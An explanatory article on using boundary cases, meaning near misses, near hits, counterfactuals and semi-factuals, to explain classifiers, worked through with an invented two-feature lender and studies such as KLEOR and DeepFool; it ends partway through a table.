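# Boundary cases as explanations of classifiers and of their sensitivity to small input changes

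## Classifiers, decision boundaries and boundary cases

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts e-mail into wanted and unwanted, and a lender's system sorts loan applicants into approved and rejected. Engineers usually build classifiers with machine learning, using an algorithm that fits a rule to many past examples with known answers. The fitted rule may contain millions of numbers, and reading them does not explain why a particular input got its answer.

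A classifier can be explained by example, by showing a person an input that falls just inside a class beside one that falls just outside it. Such inputs are called boundary cases. Software testers have long worked in a similar way, because faults in programs tend to cluster where one kind of behaviour changes to another. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, give the example of a program that accepts an e-mail address with a single dot between the letters a and b but rejects one with two dots in a row. A long list of ordinary valid addresses would not reveal the rule against consecutive dots.

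### From features to a label

A classifier's features are the facts it uses about an input. They might be the brightness values of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, or a loan applicant's income and savings. The classifier combines the features into a number called the score and compares it with a fixed cut-off called the threshold. The label, which is the answer people see, depends on which side of the threshold the score falls. In a user study for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants dealt with a finance company whose system uses six financial facts, including the share of payments made on time, to compute a creditworthiness score from 0 to 100. The company approves requests that score 50 or higher. A customer who scores 49 gets the same label as one who scores 5, so the label does not show how close the decision was.

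An invented lender with only two features makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It scores applicants by

s = 0.8a + 0.6b - 5

where a is yearly income in tens of thousands of dollars and b is savings in thousands of dollars, and it approves when s is at least 0. Each extra $10,000 of income therefore adds 0.8 to the score, and each extra $1,000 of savings adds 0.6. Take an applicant with an income of $40,000 and savings of $2,000, or (4, 2) for short. Income contributes 3.2 and savings 1.2, which makes 4.4, and subtracting 5 leaves -0.6. The lender refuses.

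With more than two classes there is usually one score per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest.

### The decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's output switches from one class to another. For the lender, it consists of all combinations of income and savings for which 0.8a + 0.6b equals 5, which form a straight line on a graph of income against savings. The income at which an applicant reaches the boundary depends on their savings. It is $62,500 for an applicant with no savings, $47,500 for one with $2,000, and $25,000 for one with $5,000.

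For classifiers with many classes, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs for which the classifier gives both classes equal scores. The definition also needs the condition that no third class scores higher, since otherwise it would include inputs where the two lowest-scoring classes tie. Nobody can change a sentence by an arbitrarily small amount, so text has no continuous boundary to cross. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, therefore treat a boundary as a division of all possible inputs into labelled groups. The local boundary around one input is then the set of inputs within a chosen distance of it, together with their labels.

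The lender's whole boundary fits into one short equation, which is unusual. A neural network, a classifier built from layers of simple connected units, also has a boundary, but it is a surface in hundreds or thousands of dimensions and is often very convoluted. Nobody can look at such a surface, but people can feed the network inputs and see where its classification changes, which is the main reason boundary cases are interesting.

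### The true class boundary

The lender uses s only to find borrowers who will repay. Suppose every applicant had a correct label, "would repay" or "would default". The line between the two groups is the true class boundary, which the lender's decision boundary may not match.

A classifier's output can change where the correct label does not, and vice versa. For example, a lender might reject only one of two applicants earning $47,000 and $48,000, even though both would repay. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, but classifiers that were not sensitive enough to such changes still labelled it a 3.

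Ordinary testing can miss a mismatch of this kind. Engineers usually take their test examples from the same collection as their training examples, so the test has the same gaps. Gardner and colleagues point to a well-known set of sentence pairs in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in the pairs where it does. A classifier can rely on such words and do well on the test while learning little about whether one sentence follows from another. Gardner and colleagues propose having experts edit test inputs slightly so that the correct answer changes. For example, a true caption about two chow dogs face to face becomes false when "dogs" is changed to "cats". Models did markedly worse on edited versions of ten datasets than on the originals, by up to 25%.

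Those edited inputs lie close to the true class boundary because experts chose them according to the correct answer. Explaining a classifier requires choosing inputs according to the classifier's own answer, whether or not it is correct. The two procedures can produce similar-looking pairs, so they are easy to confuse.

In lending, much of the true boundary also cannot be observed. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records of 390,644 applications to the American lender LendingClub. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default. It rejected the other 337,277 applications, and because nobody knows how those applicants would have repaid, the company cannot count how many it was wrong to refuse. The recorded amounts also differ between the two groups, since a rejected applicant's record shows the sum requested, while an issued loan's record may show a sum that the credit department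 had already reduced.

The true boundary can also be blurred. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty students in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about items such as bookends, and the same student often gave a different answer about such items the second time. If people's judgements supply the correct labels, the true class boundary is more of a band than a line, and a classifier whose decision boundary falls inside that band is not clearly wrong. In lending, the boundary can blur because one applicant may repay while another with the same income and savings does not, so no line based on those two features alone could separate everyone who repays from everyone who does not.

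### Why a typical case does not show the edge

The most natural way to explain a class is to give a prototype, a typical member far from the class's edges. In *Principles of Categorization*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch used the word for the clearest cases of a category as people judge them. A robin, for example, is a clearer case of a bird than a penguin is. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that more typical members share more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with members of contrasting categories. Rosch also observed, following Wittgenstein, that people can use clear cases without knowing where the boundaries are, just as two neighbours can know whose land they are standing on even if neither could say where the property line runs.

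This is convenient in daily life, but it makes a prototype of little use for finding the decision boundary. An applicant with an income of $90,000 and savings of $10,000 scores 8.2, and the lender approves. A lender that requires an income of $50,000 and ignores savings would also approve, as would one that requires $80,000. This typical approval fits all three rules, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

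Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, so they add "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly. Criticisms add variety, but they need not lie near the decision boundary. For example, an applicant with an income of $20,000 and savings of $300,000 is unusual for the lender, but its formula approves the loan by a very large margin.

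A boundary case is an input close to the decision boundary, on either side of it, that is shown to a person as an explanation. With two features, one can measure closeness by comparing the numbers directly, but this works badly with pictures. For example, Tramèr and colleagues altered a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, once by replacing the bird with a pineapple and once by adding random noise. The two changes were equally large by a standard pixel-by-pixel measure.

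Many methods therefore measure closeness inside the model. A neural network converts its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is usually much shorter than the input. If two inputs have nearly the same embedding, the network's last steps receive nearly the same numbers for both. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanation by real examples, report the objection that distances between raw inputs describe the data and reveal little about the model, which is the argument for using embeddings. The drawback is that a person may not see what makes two inputs alike. If both show something red and round, the viewer may think the colour makes them alike when the network is responding to the shape. Similarity alone also does not locate the boundary. The survey notes that the closest available example may have a different label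 from the input it is meant to explain.

### What a pair of boundary cases adds

The applicant at (4, 2) has so far received only a refusal. She can conclude that her combination of income and savings falls short, but she cannot tell by how much or whether a higher income would have helped. Now she sees two other applicants with the same savings.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
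|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | $40,000 | $2,000 | -0.60 | refused |
| Just outside | $47,000 | $2,000 | -0.04 | refused |
| Just inside | $48,000 | $2,000 | +0.04 | approved |

The two added applicants differ only in income, so income alone accounts for the change of answer, which happens somewhere between $47,000 and $48,000. The refused applicant also learns that a raise of $7,000 would not have been enough, but a raise of $8,000 would have. She can learn all this without the lender publishing its formula.

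Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that people affected by automated decisions should be told what change would have led to a different decision. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant whose income is £30,000 and tells her that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They want the change to be as small as possible, but the applicant cannot tell from the approved figure alone whether £35,000 would have been enough. If the bank also told her that it would have refused her at £44,000, that would be unlikely.

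*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares how many labelled examples a learner needs to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. If the examples are drawn at random, the learner needs on the order of 1,000. If the learner chooses which examples to ask about, halving the remaining interval each time, it needs about 10. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, for any level of precision.

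That result assumes the learner already knows that there is a single threshold on a single scale. The refused applicant does not know this about her lender, and it is false, because the lender's decision also depends on savings. Zhu and colleagues also consider a learner that draws its boundary halfway between two examples, at right angles to the line joining them. Given the income pair, this learner would put the boundary at an income of $47,500, whatever an applicant's savings. But if the applicant at (4, 2) had $3,000 in savings instead of $2,000, she would score exactly 0, and the lender would approve her on her present income.

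People make such leaps too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that refuses a 32-year-old and suggests raising her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will probably assume that a balance above $14,000 is also acceptable, and that it won't matter if she is two years older by the time she has saved the money. With the invented lender, more savings can never hurt, because savings only add to the score. With a random forest, a common classifier that combines the outputs of many small decision trees, either assumption can be wrong, and the suggested figure doesn't show which kind of model produced it.

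### Three questions

When a classifier has no formula to solve, one can find boundary cases by searching existing records for near misses (similar cases with a different label) and near hits (similar cases with the same label), or by constructing new inputs and testing them.

A boundary case such as the income pair supports a firm conclusion about income at one level of savings. How far that conclusion applies to other applicants depends on the shape of the boundary around these two, which the pair does not show.

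Boundary cases show where a system's answer changes, not where the system stops being reliable. The set of inputs on which a system is right often enough for its purpose is called its competence region, and the lender's line at $47,500 does not mark the limit of that region. An applicant with a very large income from a source the lender has never dealt with is far from the line, on the approved side, but the lender's past loans may provide no evidence about whether such a person repays.

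## Near misses and near hits among existing cases

Around 1970, Patrick Winston at MIT wrote a program that learned what an arch is from a handful of scenes made of toy blocks. Minsky and Papert (1971) describe the procedure in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*. A teacher showed the program each scene and told it whether the scene was an arch. The program converted each scene into a list of the blocks and the relations between them, such as one block supporting another.

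The teacher began with an arch, in which two upright blocks held up a third, and the program stored its description under that name. The teacher then showed a scene in which the uprights touched and said that it was not an arch. The program compared the two descriptions and marked contact between the uprights as forbidden. In another scene that was not an arch, the uprights did not support the top block, so the program marked support as required. Then the teacher showed an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. The program looked up the smallest class it knew that included both shapes, which was "prism". After four scenes, it had a workable definition of an arch as a prism resting on two upright blocks that do not touch.

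Winston called a negative example of this kind a near miss. It is informative because it differs from an arch in only one important respect, so that difference must be what rules it out. If a scene differs from an arch in ten respects, any one of them or any combination could be responsible, which leaves 1,023 possible explanations. Winston returned to the arch in a 2010 lecture, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, and told his students that they had "learned something definite from a single example".

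The program learned quickly partly because the teacher picked the scenes and people had already given it the relations it needed to describe them. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* presents a later program, ALIGN, which searches its earlier examples for near misses instead of relying on a teacher to supply them. ALIGN did better than the same kind of learning without near misses, both on hand-drawn sketches and on maps from a strategy game.

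Explaining a classifier reverses the roles of teacher and learner, since the classifier already has the concept and a person has to learn it. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, propose that near misses which help a machine learn will also help a person understand what the machine has learned. A light bulb, for example, is easier to explain by contrasting it with a candle than with a cat, an illustration they borrow from the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Arthur Markman. Near misses that explain a classifier lie just across its decision boundary, rather than just across the true class boundary as Winston's did.

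### Four terms, one refused applicant

The lender from the previous section refused the applicant at (4, 2), who earns $40,000 and has $2,000 in savings. Her application is the query, the input whose classification needs explaining. Suppose the lender's files contain records of three other applicants.

| Applicant | Score | Decision | Distance from the query | Distance from the approved case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
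| (5, 2) | +0.20 | approved | 1.00 | 0 |
| (4.4, 2) | -0.28 | refused | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| (5.1, 1.5) | -0.02 | refused | 1.21 | 0.51 |

The distances are straight-line distances on a graph of income (in tens of thousands of dollars) against savings (in thousands).

For this query, (5, 2) is a near miss, a similar input that the classifier puts in a different class, and (4.4, 2) is a near hit, a similar input that it puts in the same class. A counterfactual is a changed version of the query that gets a different output, as in "If only your income were $50,000, we would have approved the loan." A semi-factual is a notably changed version of the query that still gets the same output, as in "Even if your income were $44,000, we would still have refused."

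Near misses and near hits are other existing cases, while counterfactuals and semi-factuals are altered versions of the query. One record can often serve as both. For example, the approved applicant at (5, 2) is a near miss, and her figures also provide a counterfactual for the refused applicant. But a counterfactual can also be constructed, by making up an applicant at (4.8, 2) and running the classifier on those figures. A near hit may also be useless as a semi-factual. An applicant refused on an income of $40,100 would be a very close near hit, but the fact that an extra $100 makes no difference would be a weak explanation.

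There is less agreement on how notable the change should be. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) defines the semi-factual as the case farthest from the query that still has the query's label. If the lender's files included an applicant with no income and no savings, she would be 4.47 from the query, farther than anyone in the table, and would be the semi-factual under this definition. "Even if you had no income and no savings, we would still have refused you" is true, but the applicant learns nothing from it about where the boundary is. A useful semi-factual has to differ from the query in the direction of the boundary.

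Kaufman and Levy (2025), in *Explainable AI Approach using Near Misses Analysis*, use "near miss" in an unrelated sense, for the labels that a network ranks just below its top one. If a network labels a photograph "black swan", the near misses might be "American coot" and "goose". Such a list shows which classes the network treats as similar, but it doesn't include a second picture to compare with the first.

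### "If only" and "even if"

*"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023), a survey of semi-factual explanation, describes experiments published by Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne in 2002 on how "if only" and "even if" affect people's judgments of cause. In a story like those they used, Philip eats an ice-cream sundae and has an allergic reaction. Some people consider that if only he had not chosen the sundae, he would have been fine. Others consider that even if he had chosen the banana split, which also contains ice cream, he would still have had the reaction. McCloy and Byrne found that "if only" made people judge the choice of dessert to be more of a cause of the outcome, and "even if" made them judge it to be less of one.

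Both judgements are reasonable for Philip, but an "even if" statement could harm the refused applicant. If the lender truthfully tells her that it would still refuse her at $44,000, she may well conclude that her income is not what matters, when $48,000 would be enough. Aryal and Keane point out that semi-factuals tend to convince people that the outcome was inevitable and discourage them from questioning it, and they ask that such explanations not mislead. A lender that wanted fewer complaints could use only "even if" statements without ever saying anything false. A counterfactual on the same feature would correct the applicant's impression.

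### Choosing cases by hand-drawn curves

Most early methods for retrieving such cases came from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a system handles a new problem by looking up similar old ones. Its standard classifier is k-nearest neighbours, which finds the k stored cases most similar to the query and predicts the query's class by a vote among them. Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argued that a case lying between the query and the class boundary is a more convincing explanation than the obvious choice, the most similar stored case.

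Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, illustrate the idea with drink driving. To persuade a friend that she is over the limit, one could mention someone of her weight who drank the same amount and was over. It would be more persuasive to mention someone who drank less and was still over. This is an a fortiori argument, in which a conclusion that holds in a harder case must also hold in an easier one.

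To find such cases, Doyle and colleagues replaced similarity with a measure of usefulness, which they called explanation utility:

utility(x) = sum over features f of w(f) × u(f; q, x, c)

Here q is the query, x is a stored case of the same class c, and w(f) is the weight of feature f. The function u is a curve that an expert draws for each feature and class. If the query is judged over the limit, the curve for alcohol gives a high value to stored cases in which the person drank less than in the query, and a low value to those in which the person drank more. If the query is judged under the limit, the curve is reversed. The system shows the user the case with the highest total.

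In a test that Cummins and Bridge describe, an expert preferred the case chosen by utility to the nearest neighbour in eight comparisons out of nine. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query. Nine comparisons by one expert are weak evidence, but the exception makes sense because an identical precedent has no differences from the query to dispute.

Doyle and colleagues also noticed that the most extreme case isn't the most convincing one. A reading over the limit after one small beer suggests a faulty breathalyser, or at least a very unusual person. Because cases at the edge of a class may look like outliers, the experts' curves fall again as the difference from the query grows. How quickly they should fall depends on the subject. For bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children, medical experts wanted the value of a difference in age to drop off more sharply than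 it does for alcohol.

The method has had at least one hospital trial. According to *Knowledge light mechanism for explanation in case based reasoning*, clinicians at the Kern Medical Center in Bakersfield, California, used a system built on it during the bronchiolitis season. Doyle and Cunningham, in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, found that the explanations made the system more useful to practitioners. But the system also displayed its confidence and a text pointing out the relevant features of each precedent, so the benefit cannot be attributed to the choice of case alone.

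The main drawback is the work of drawing the curves. A problem with five features and two classes needs ten, and Aryal and Keane mention a user test in which the researchers had to redraw theirs halfway through.

### Three rules that need no expert

Cummins and Bridge wanted the same kind of case without the curves. Their method, KLEOR, uses only the similarity measure that the classifier already has:

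Sim(x, q) = sum of w(a) × sim(a; x, q), divided by the sum of the weights w(a)

For a numerical feature a, sim is 1 minus the difference between the two values divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature such as sex, sim is 1 if the values match and 0 otherwise.

The method begins by finding M, the near miss most similar to the query. The boundary must run somewhere between the query and M, so M shows in which direction to look. Cummins and Bridge give three rules for choosing the explanation from the stored cases in the query's class:

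- Sim-Miss chooses the case x with the highest Sim(x, M).
- Global-Sim does the same, but considers only cases for which Sim(q, x) > Sim(q, M).
- Attr-Sim counts, for each case, the features on which sim(a; q, x) > sim(a; q, M). It keeps the cases with the highest count and chooses the one among them with the highest Sim(x, M).

In the lender's files, M is the approved applicant at (5, 2). Using straight-line distance, Sim-Miss selects the refused applicant at (5.1, 1.5), who is 0.51 from M, while (4.4, 2) is 0.60 away. Global-Sim excludes (5.1, 1.5) because she is 1.21 from the query, farther than M, and so does not lie between the query and M. It selects (4.4, 2) instead. Attr-Sim also selects (4.4, 2), because it is closer than M to the query in income, while (5.1, 1.5) is not closer on either feature.

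Neither answer is ideal. The applicant at (5.1, 1.5) scored -0.02 and is almost on the decision boundary, but she has less in savings than the query applicant, who may conclude that savings were the whole problem. The applicant at (4.4, 2) gives a cleaner comparison but shows only that $4,000 more is too little. A refused applicant at (4.7, 2) would make the explanation much better, and all three rules would choose her, but the files contain no such case and a different retrieval rule would not make up for that.

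The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Cummins and Bridge add up the similarities feature by feature instead of taking the straight-line distance. By that measure, if income and savings have equal ranges on the graph, both refused applicants are 0.6 from M, so Sim-Miss has to break a tie.

When several neighbours vote, the stored case closest to the query may belong to the other class and be outvoted two to one. The decision boundary then does not lie in the direction of that case, and a case found between that case and the query may be no closer to the boundary than the query is. Cummins and Bridge therefore require M to be farther from the nearest hit H than the query q is, that is, Sim(q, H) > Sim(M, H). The applicant at (5, 2) passes because it is 0.60 from the nearest hit, while the query is 0.40 from it.

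### What convinced people in Dublin

Cummins and Bridge tested the rules on data that Doyle had shared with them, from Dublin pubs on an evening in February 2005. The data recorded the weight, sex, time spent drinking, units of alcohol and last meal of 127 people, and whether a breathalyser put each of them over the limit. The rules often found no suitable case and fell back on the nearest hit. Over 4,200 test queries, this happened 20% of the time with Sim-Miss, 24% with Attr-Sim and 41% with Global-Sim. The hand-drawn curves failed only 5% of the time, since they require little more than a case of the right class.

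Thirty staff and students from the researchers' department then compared pairs of explanations and said which better convinced them of the prediction. Sim-Miss beat the hand-drawn curves 27 to 2, with one person undecided. Attr-Sim beat them 22 to 6 and Global-Sim 21 to 6. Sim-Miss and Attr-Sim tied at 14 each, and both clearly beat Global-Sim.

So the rule with the known geometrical flaw did at least as well as the two that correct it. Sixteen of the thirty had heard of marginal cases beforehand, which might have influenced them, but the other fourteen preferred Sim-Miss to the curves by 13 to 1. Cummins and Bridge concede that better curves might have done better. More seriously, every prediction in the test was correct, so the result shows that people find marginal cases convincing, but not whether they would have accepted a wrong prediction on the strength of the same cases.

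Marginal cases are also especially likely to be mislabelled. A mislabelled case tends to be at the edge of its recorded class, among cases of the other class. KLEOR searches this region, and all three rules finally choose the eligible case closest to M. Cummins and Bridge suggest choosing a moderately close case instead, which would have roughly the same effect as Doyle's falling curves.

KLEOR uses the class stored with each case, which may differ from the present classifier's output even if the record is accurate. In a lender's archive, for example, the stored class could be a former loan officer's decision. A near miss according to the stored classes may therefore not be a near miss for the classifier, so anyone explaining the classifier should run it on every retrieved case.

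### A small model around the query

Both approaches above treat closeness to the boundary indirectly, through curves or a near miss. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2009), Nugent and colleagues estimate it with a second, simpler model. They fit a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, to the stored cases around the query. The regression gives a probability for each neighbour in the query's class, and the neighbour closest to the regression's dividing line becomes the explanation.

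Given enough of the invented lender's decisions, the local formula would come close to the lender's straight boundary. If both refused applicants were candidates, it would choose the one at (5.1, 1.5), as Sim-Miss does, because her score is nearest to zero. Unlike KLEOR, it would also provide weights, which show that her higher income counted in her favour and her lower savings against her. This answers the objection that a user without expert knowledge may not see why a precedent is relevant. The method works as long as the boundary near the query is roughly straight.

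Aryal and Keane report that users found these explanations more satisfying than ordinary nearest neighbours, and were more confident in them. Nugent and colleagues did not compare their method with others in computational tests, so Aryal and Keane did.

They ran the local model and the three KLEOR rules on seven tables of data, with between 392 and 39,239 rows, and looked for a semi-factual for every row. They added a simple method of their own, called Most Distant Neighbours. It takes one feature at a time and looks for a case in the same class that differs greatly from the query on that feature and matches it on the others. The score for a case is

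(number of matching features / number of features) + (difference on the chosen feature / largest such difference)

Most Distant Neighbours found the most distant semi-factuals on four of the seven datasets. The local model came a close second on distance and usually changed fewer features. The KLEOR rules found cases closer to the near miss, which is what they search for. On three datasets, every case that Most Distant Neighbours chose differed from the query in more than three features, even though its score rewards matching features.

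Aryal and Keane recommend the local model and their own method as baselines for later work. Their ranking depends heavily on the view that a semi-factual should be as far from the query as possible, and one of the measures was their own method's score. Closeness to the near miss matters more for a reader who wants to locate the boundary, and KLEOR did best on that measure. The benchmark had no human participants, and Aryal and Keane call the shortage of user studies a severe limitation.

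These rules are old for the field, but two of them, Sim-Miss and Global-Sim, are still available to programmers in a software library, according to the documentation page DEEL's *KLEOR*. Yampolsky and colleagues adapted retrieval to random forests by changing the distance measure. The simplest version counts the trees in which two inputs end up at the same final branch. If that happens in 70 trees out of 100, the distance is 0.3. Features that the forest ignores therefore don't affect which case counts as near.

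### Finding near misses among pictures

For neural networks, the usual counterpart is distance in an embedding, but the choice of embedding is open. In 2022 researchers compared the options on 1,100 greyscale photographs of cast metal parts. Of these, 419 showed sound parts and 681 showed parts with defects such as scratches and blowholes. The researchers also used about 15,000 images of handwritten 1s and 7s. They trained a small neural network for each collection, with accuracies of 96.82% on the castings and 99.72% on the digits.

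They then searched the training pictures for near hits and near misses by comparing raw pixels, embeddings from a general-purpose image network called VGG16, and embeddings from the classifier they wanted to explain. For each, they tried three measures of distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers, and cosine distance compares only the directions of two lists of numbers.

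The classifier's own embedding gave more informative near misses than the VGG16 embedding, most visibly for the digits. For a picture of a 7, it retrieved 1s with something like a corner at the top, which suggests that the corner affects the classification. The VGG16 embedding soon retrieved plain vertical strokes, which are typical 1s and reveal little about the boundary between 1s and 7s. The advantage was much smaller on the castings. The researchers suspect this is because the parts look so alike that any reasonable embedding will pick up on the defects.

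The three distance measures retrieved the same pictures in only about 30% of cases, though the retrieved pictures looked much alike and no measure was clearly better. When someone receives a single near miss, which picture they see will therefore often depend on the distance measure used, and nobody has a strong reason to choose one measure over another.

In the classifier's own embedding, the same few near misses also kept coming up for different queries. They may be the 1s that most resemble a 7, which would make them good examples of the boundary between the two classes but less specific to the query picture. The researchers made all these judgements by inspecting random samples themselves. They did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether the pictures they found more telling help anyone else understand the classifier.

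Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that neighbours with hundreds or thousands of features may be too complex for a person to interpret, even when they fully determine the classifier's answer. In their example, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels a handwritten digit as a 4. The closest 9 in the training data is a separate drawing by someone else, and it does not show which of the differences matter. They constructed a new picture instead and found that changing 13 of the 784 pixels was enough to make the answer a 9.

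### Near misses as changed rules

Distances between lists of numbers are poorly suited to Winston's arches, which depend on relations between blocks, such as whether one supports another. Rabold and colleagues returned to such relations with inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces readable rules. It can learn, for example, that A is the grandfather of B if A is male, A is a parent of some C, and C is a parent of B. In their example family, Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is male and the father of Tom, who is Kate's father.

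The GENME algorithm makes a near miss by changing one part of the rule and looking for people who satisfy the changed version. Replacing "male" with "female" leads to Jodie, Kate's grandmother. Replacing "parent" with "child" throughout leads to Mat, Ian's grandson. GENME ranks near misses by how many people in the original explanation it has to replace. Jodie requires one replacement, since she takes Ian's place while Tom and Kate keep theirs, and Mat requires two. The explanation can then include the decisive difference in words: Jodie is not Kate's grandfather because she is not male.

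Ranking the near misses is essential because most of the examples that don't fit a rule can qualify. Rabold and colleagues also applied GENME to a rule for finding files that a user could delete, under which a file is irrelevant if the same folder contains a newer file of the same type. Of 80 files that did not fit the rule, 68 qualified as near misses for a given file, but only one was at the closest level. A person must specify in advance which terms are opposites, such as "older" and "newer".

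Rabold and colleagues asked 73 people to compare four kinds of explanation for the grandfather relation and for arches: the general rule, an example, a near miss and a far miss. Participants also rated how helpful each kind was for different purposes, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Grandfather: understanding the concept | Grandfather: what it excludes | Arch: understanding the concept | Arch: what it excludes |
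|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 4.97 | 2.95 | 4.45 | 3.25 |
| Example | 4.52 | 2.62 | 4.70 | 2.73 |
| Near miss | 2.93 | 4.30 | 2.70 | 3.95 |
| Far miss | 2.19 | 3.67 | 2.36 | 3.82 |

People rated near misses highest for learning what a concept excludes and much lower for learning what it is. They rarely chose the near miss when they could pick only one explanation, but when they could pick two for the arch, their favourite pair was an example and a near miss. This preference is consistent with the argument for showing inputs from both sides of a boundary. For arches, the near miss did only slightly better than the far miss, perhaps because the far miss was still fairly close to an arch, with touching uprights and a top block of a different shape. These results are opinions about helpfulness, and other experiments have measured what people actually learn.

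Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, applied the idea to facial expressions of pain, which look much like expressions of disgust. Telling them apart matters for patients who cannot speak, such as people with advanced dementia. The data were video sequences in which experts had marked each facial movement, such as lowering the brows or tightening the eyelids. A program learned rules for each class, and the researchers searched for the disgust sequence most similar to a given pain sequence. They used real sequences because an artificial one might show an expression that nobody makes.

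They treated each sequence as the set of movements that the rules had used, and measured similarity by the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If one face lowers the brows, raises the cheeks and tightens the eyelids, and another lowers the brows, raises the cheeks and wrinkles the nose, they share two of four items and score 0.5. The explanation lists the differences between sequences, with an average of 4.52 items for near misses and 6.72 for far misses, the least similar sequences.

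Near misses did not always give shorter lists than far misses. When Finzel and colleagues used every recorded timing relation in a sequence and divided the number of shared items by the size of the smaller set instead, the lists averaged 69.76 items for near misses and 57.49 for far misses. This measure can give a short sequence a high score against a very long one, even though the long one contains many items that the short one lacks.

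Finzel and colleagues also had the program learn rules about timing, such as that lowering the brows overlaps with closing the eyes when a person is in pain. With those rules the search found no near misses, because the rules for pain and for disgust had no relation in common, so every similarity was zero. They take this as a sign that timing separates the two expressions well. But the timing rules covered only 42 of the disgust sequences, while the rules without timing covered 93, so the pain and disgust rules may have had nothing in common partly because the timing rules left so much out.

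## What sensitivity means and how distance to the boundary measures it

A classifier's sensitivity is how readily its output changes when its input changes a little. A common measure of it is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the input's class. In the invented lender's files, the approved applicant most similar to the refused one at (4, 2) is 1.00 away from her. The boundary is closer than that, and its position does not depend on who else has applied.

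Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write this distance as the answer to a minimisation problem:

distance(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which class(x + r) differs from class(x)

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, r is a list of changes to those numbers, and ‖r‖ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

There may be no smallest change that reverses a decision. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0, so an approved applicant who moved exactly onto the boundary would still be approved, and for every refused point there is another refused point slightly closer to her. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) avoids this problem by looking for the closest point on the boundary itself. This doesn't change the distance, because there are refused points arbitrarily close to that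 boundary point.

### When the boundary is straight

The lender's boundary is simple enough that we can solve the problem by hand. The refused applicant scores -0.6, so she needs a change that adds 0.6. Changing her income by r1 and her savings by r2 adds 0.8r1 + 0.6r2. Among changes of the same length, the one that adds the most is proportional to the weights, with 0.8 of income for every 0.6 of savings. This direction is at right angles to the boundary, and a change of length 1 along it adds 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1 to the score.

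She therefore needs a change of length 0.6, made up of 0.48 in income and 0.36 in savings. This change takes her to (4.48, 2.36), an income of $44,800 and savings of $2,360. If she could change only her income, she would need another 0.75, or $7,500. With savings alone, she would need another 1.0, or $1,000.

The same reasoning works for any linear classifier, one whose score is a weighted sum s = w·x + b:

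distance = |s| / ‖w‖

nearest boundary point = x - (s / ‖w‖²) w

Dividing by ‖w‖ converts the score into a distance. If the lender multiplied its formula by ten, the applicant's score would be -6, but every decision would stay the same. The weight vector would also be ten times as long, so the distance would still be 0.6.

With more than two classes, the gap between the top score and another class's score replaces s. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' geometry implies that the nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph 10 for cat, 9 for dog and 8 for fox. If each unit of distance can close the gap between cat and dog by at most 1, and the gap between cat and fox by at most 4, then the dog boundary is 1 away and the fox boundary is only 0.5 away.

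### The answer depends on the units

Suppose the lender starts recording savings in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands. The applicant at (4, 2) becomes (4, 20), the weight on savings falls from 0.6 to 0.06, and every decision stays the same. But an extra $1,000 in savings now counts as a change of 10 instead of 1, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary barely alters savings.

Measuring the size of a change differently has a similar effect. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) give the general formula in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, where the way one measures the size of a change determines how one measures the length of the weights. If the size of a change is the sum of its parts, the distance is the score divided by the largest weight. If the size is the largest part, the distance is the score divided by the sum of the weights.

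| How the size of a change is measured | Income at the nearest boundary point | Savings there |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, savings in thousands | $44,800 | $2,360 |
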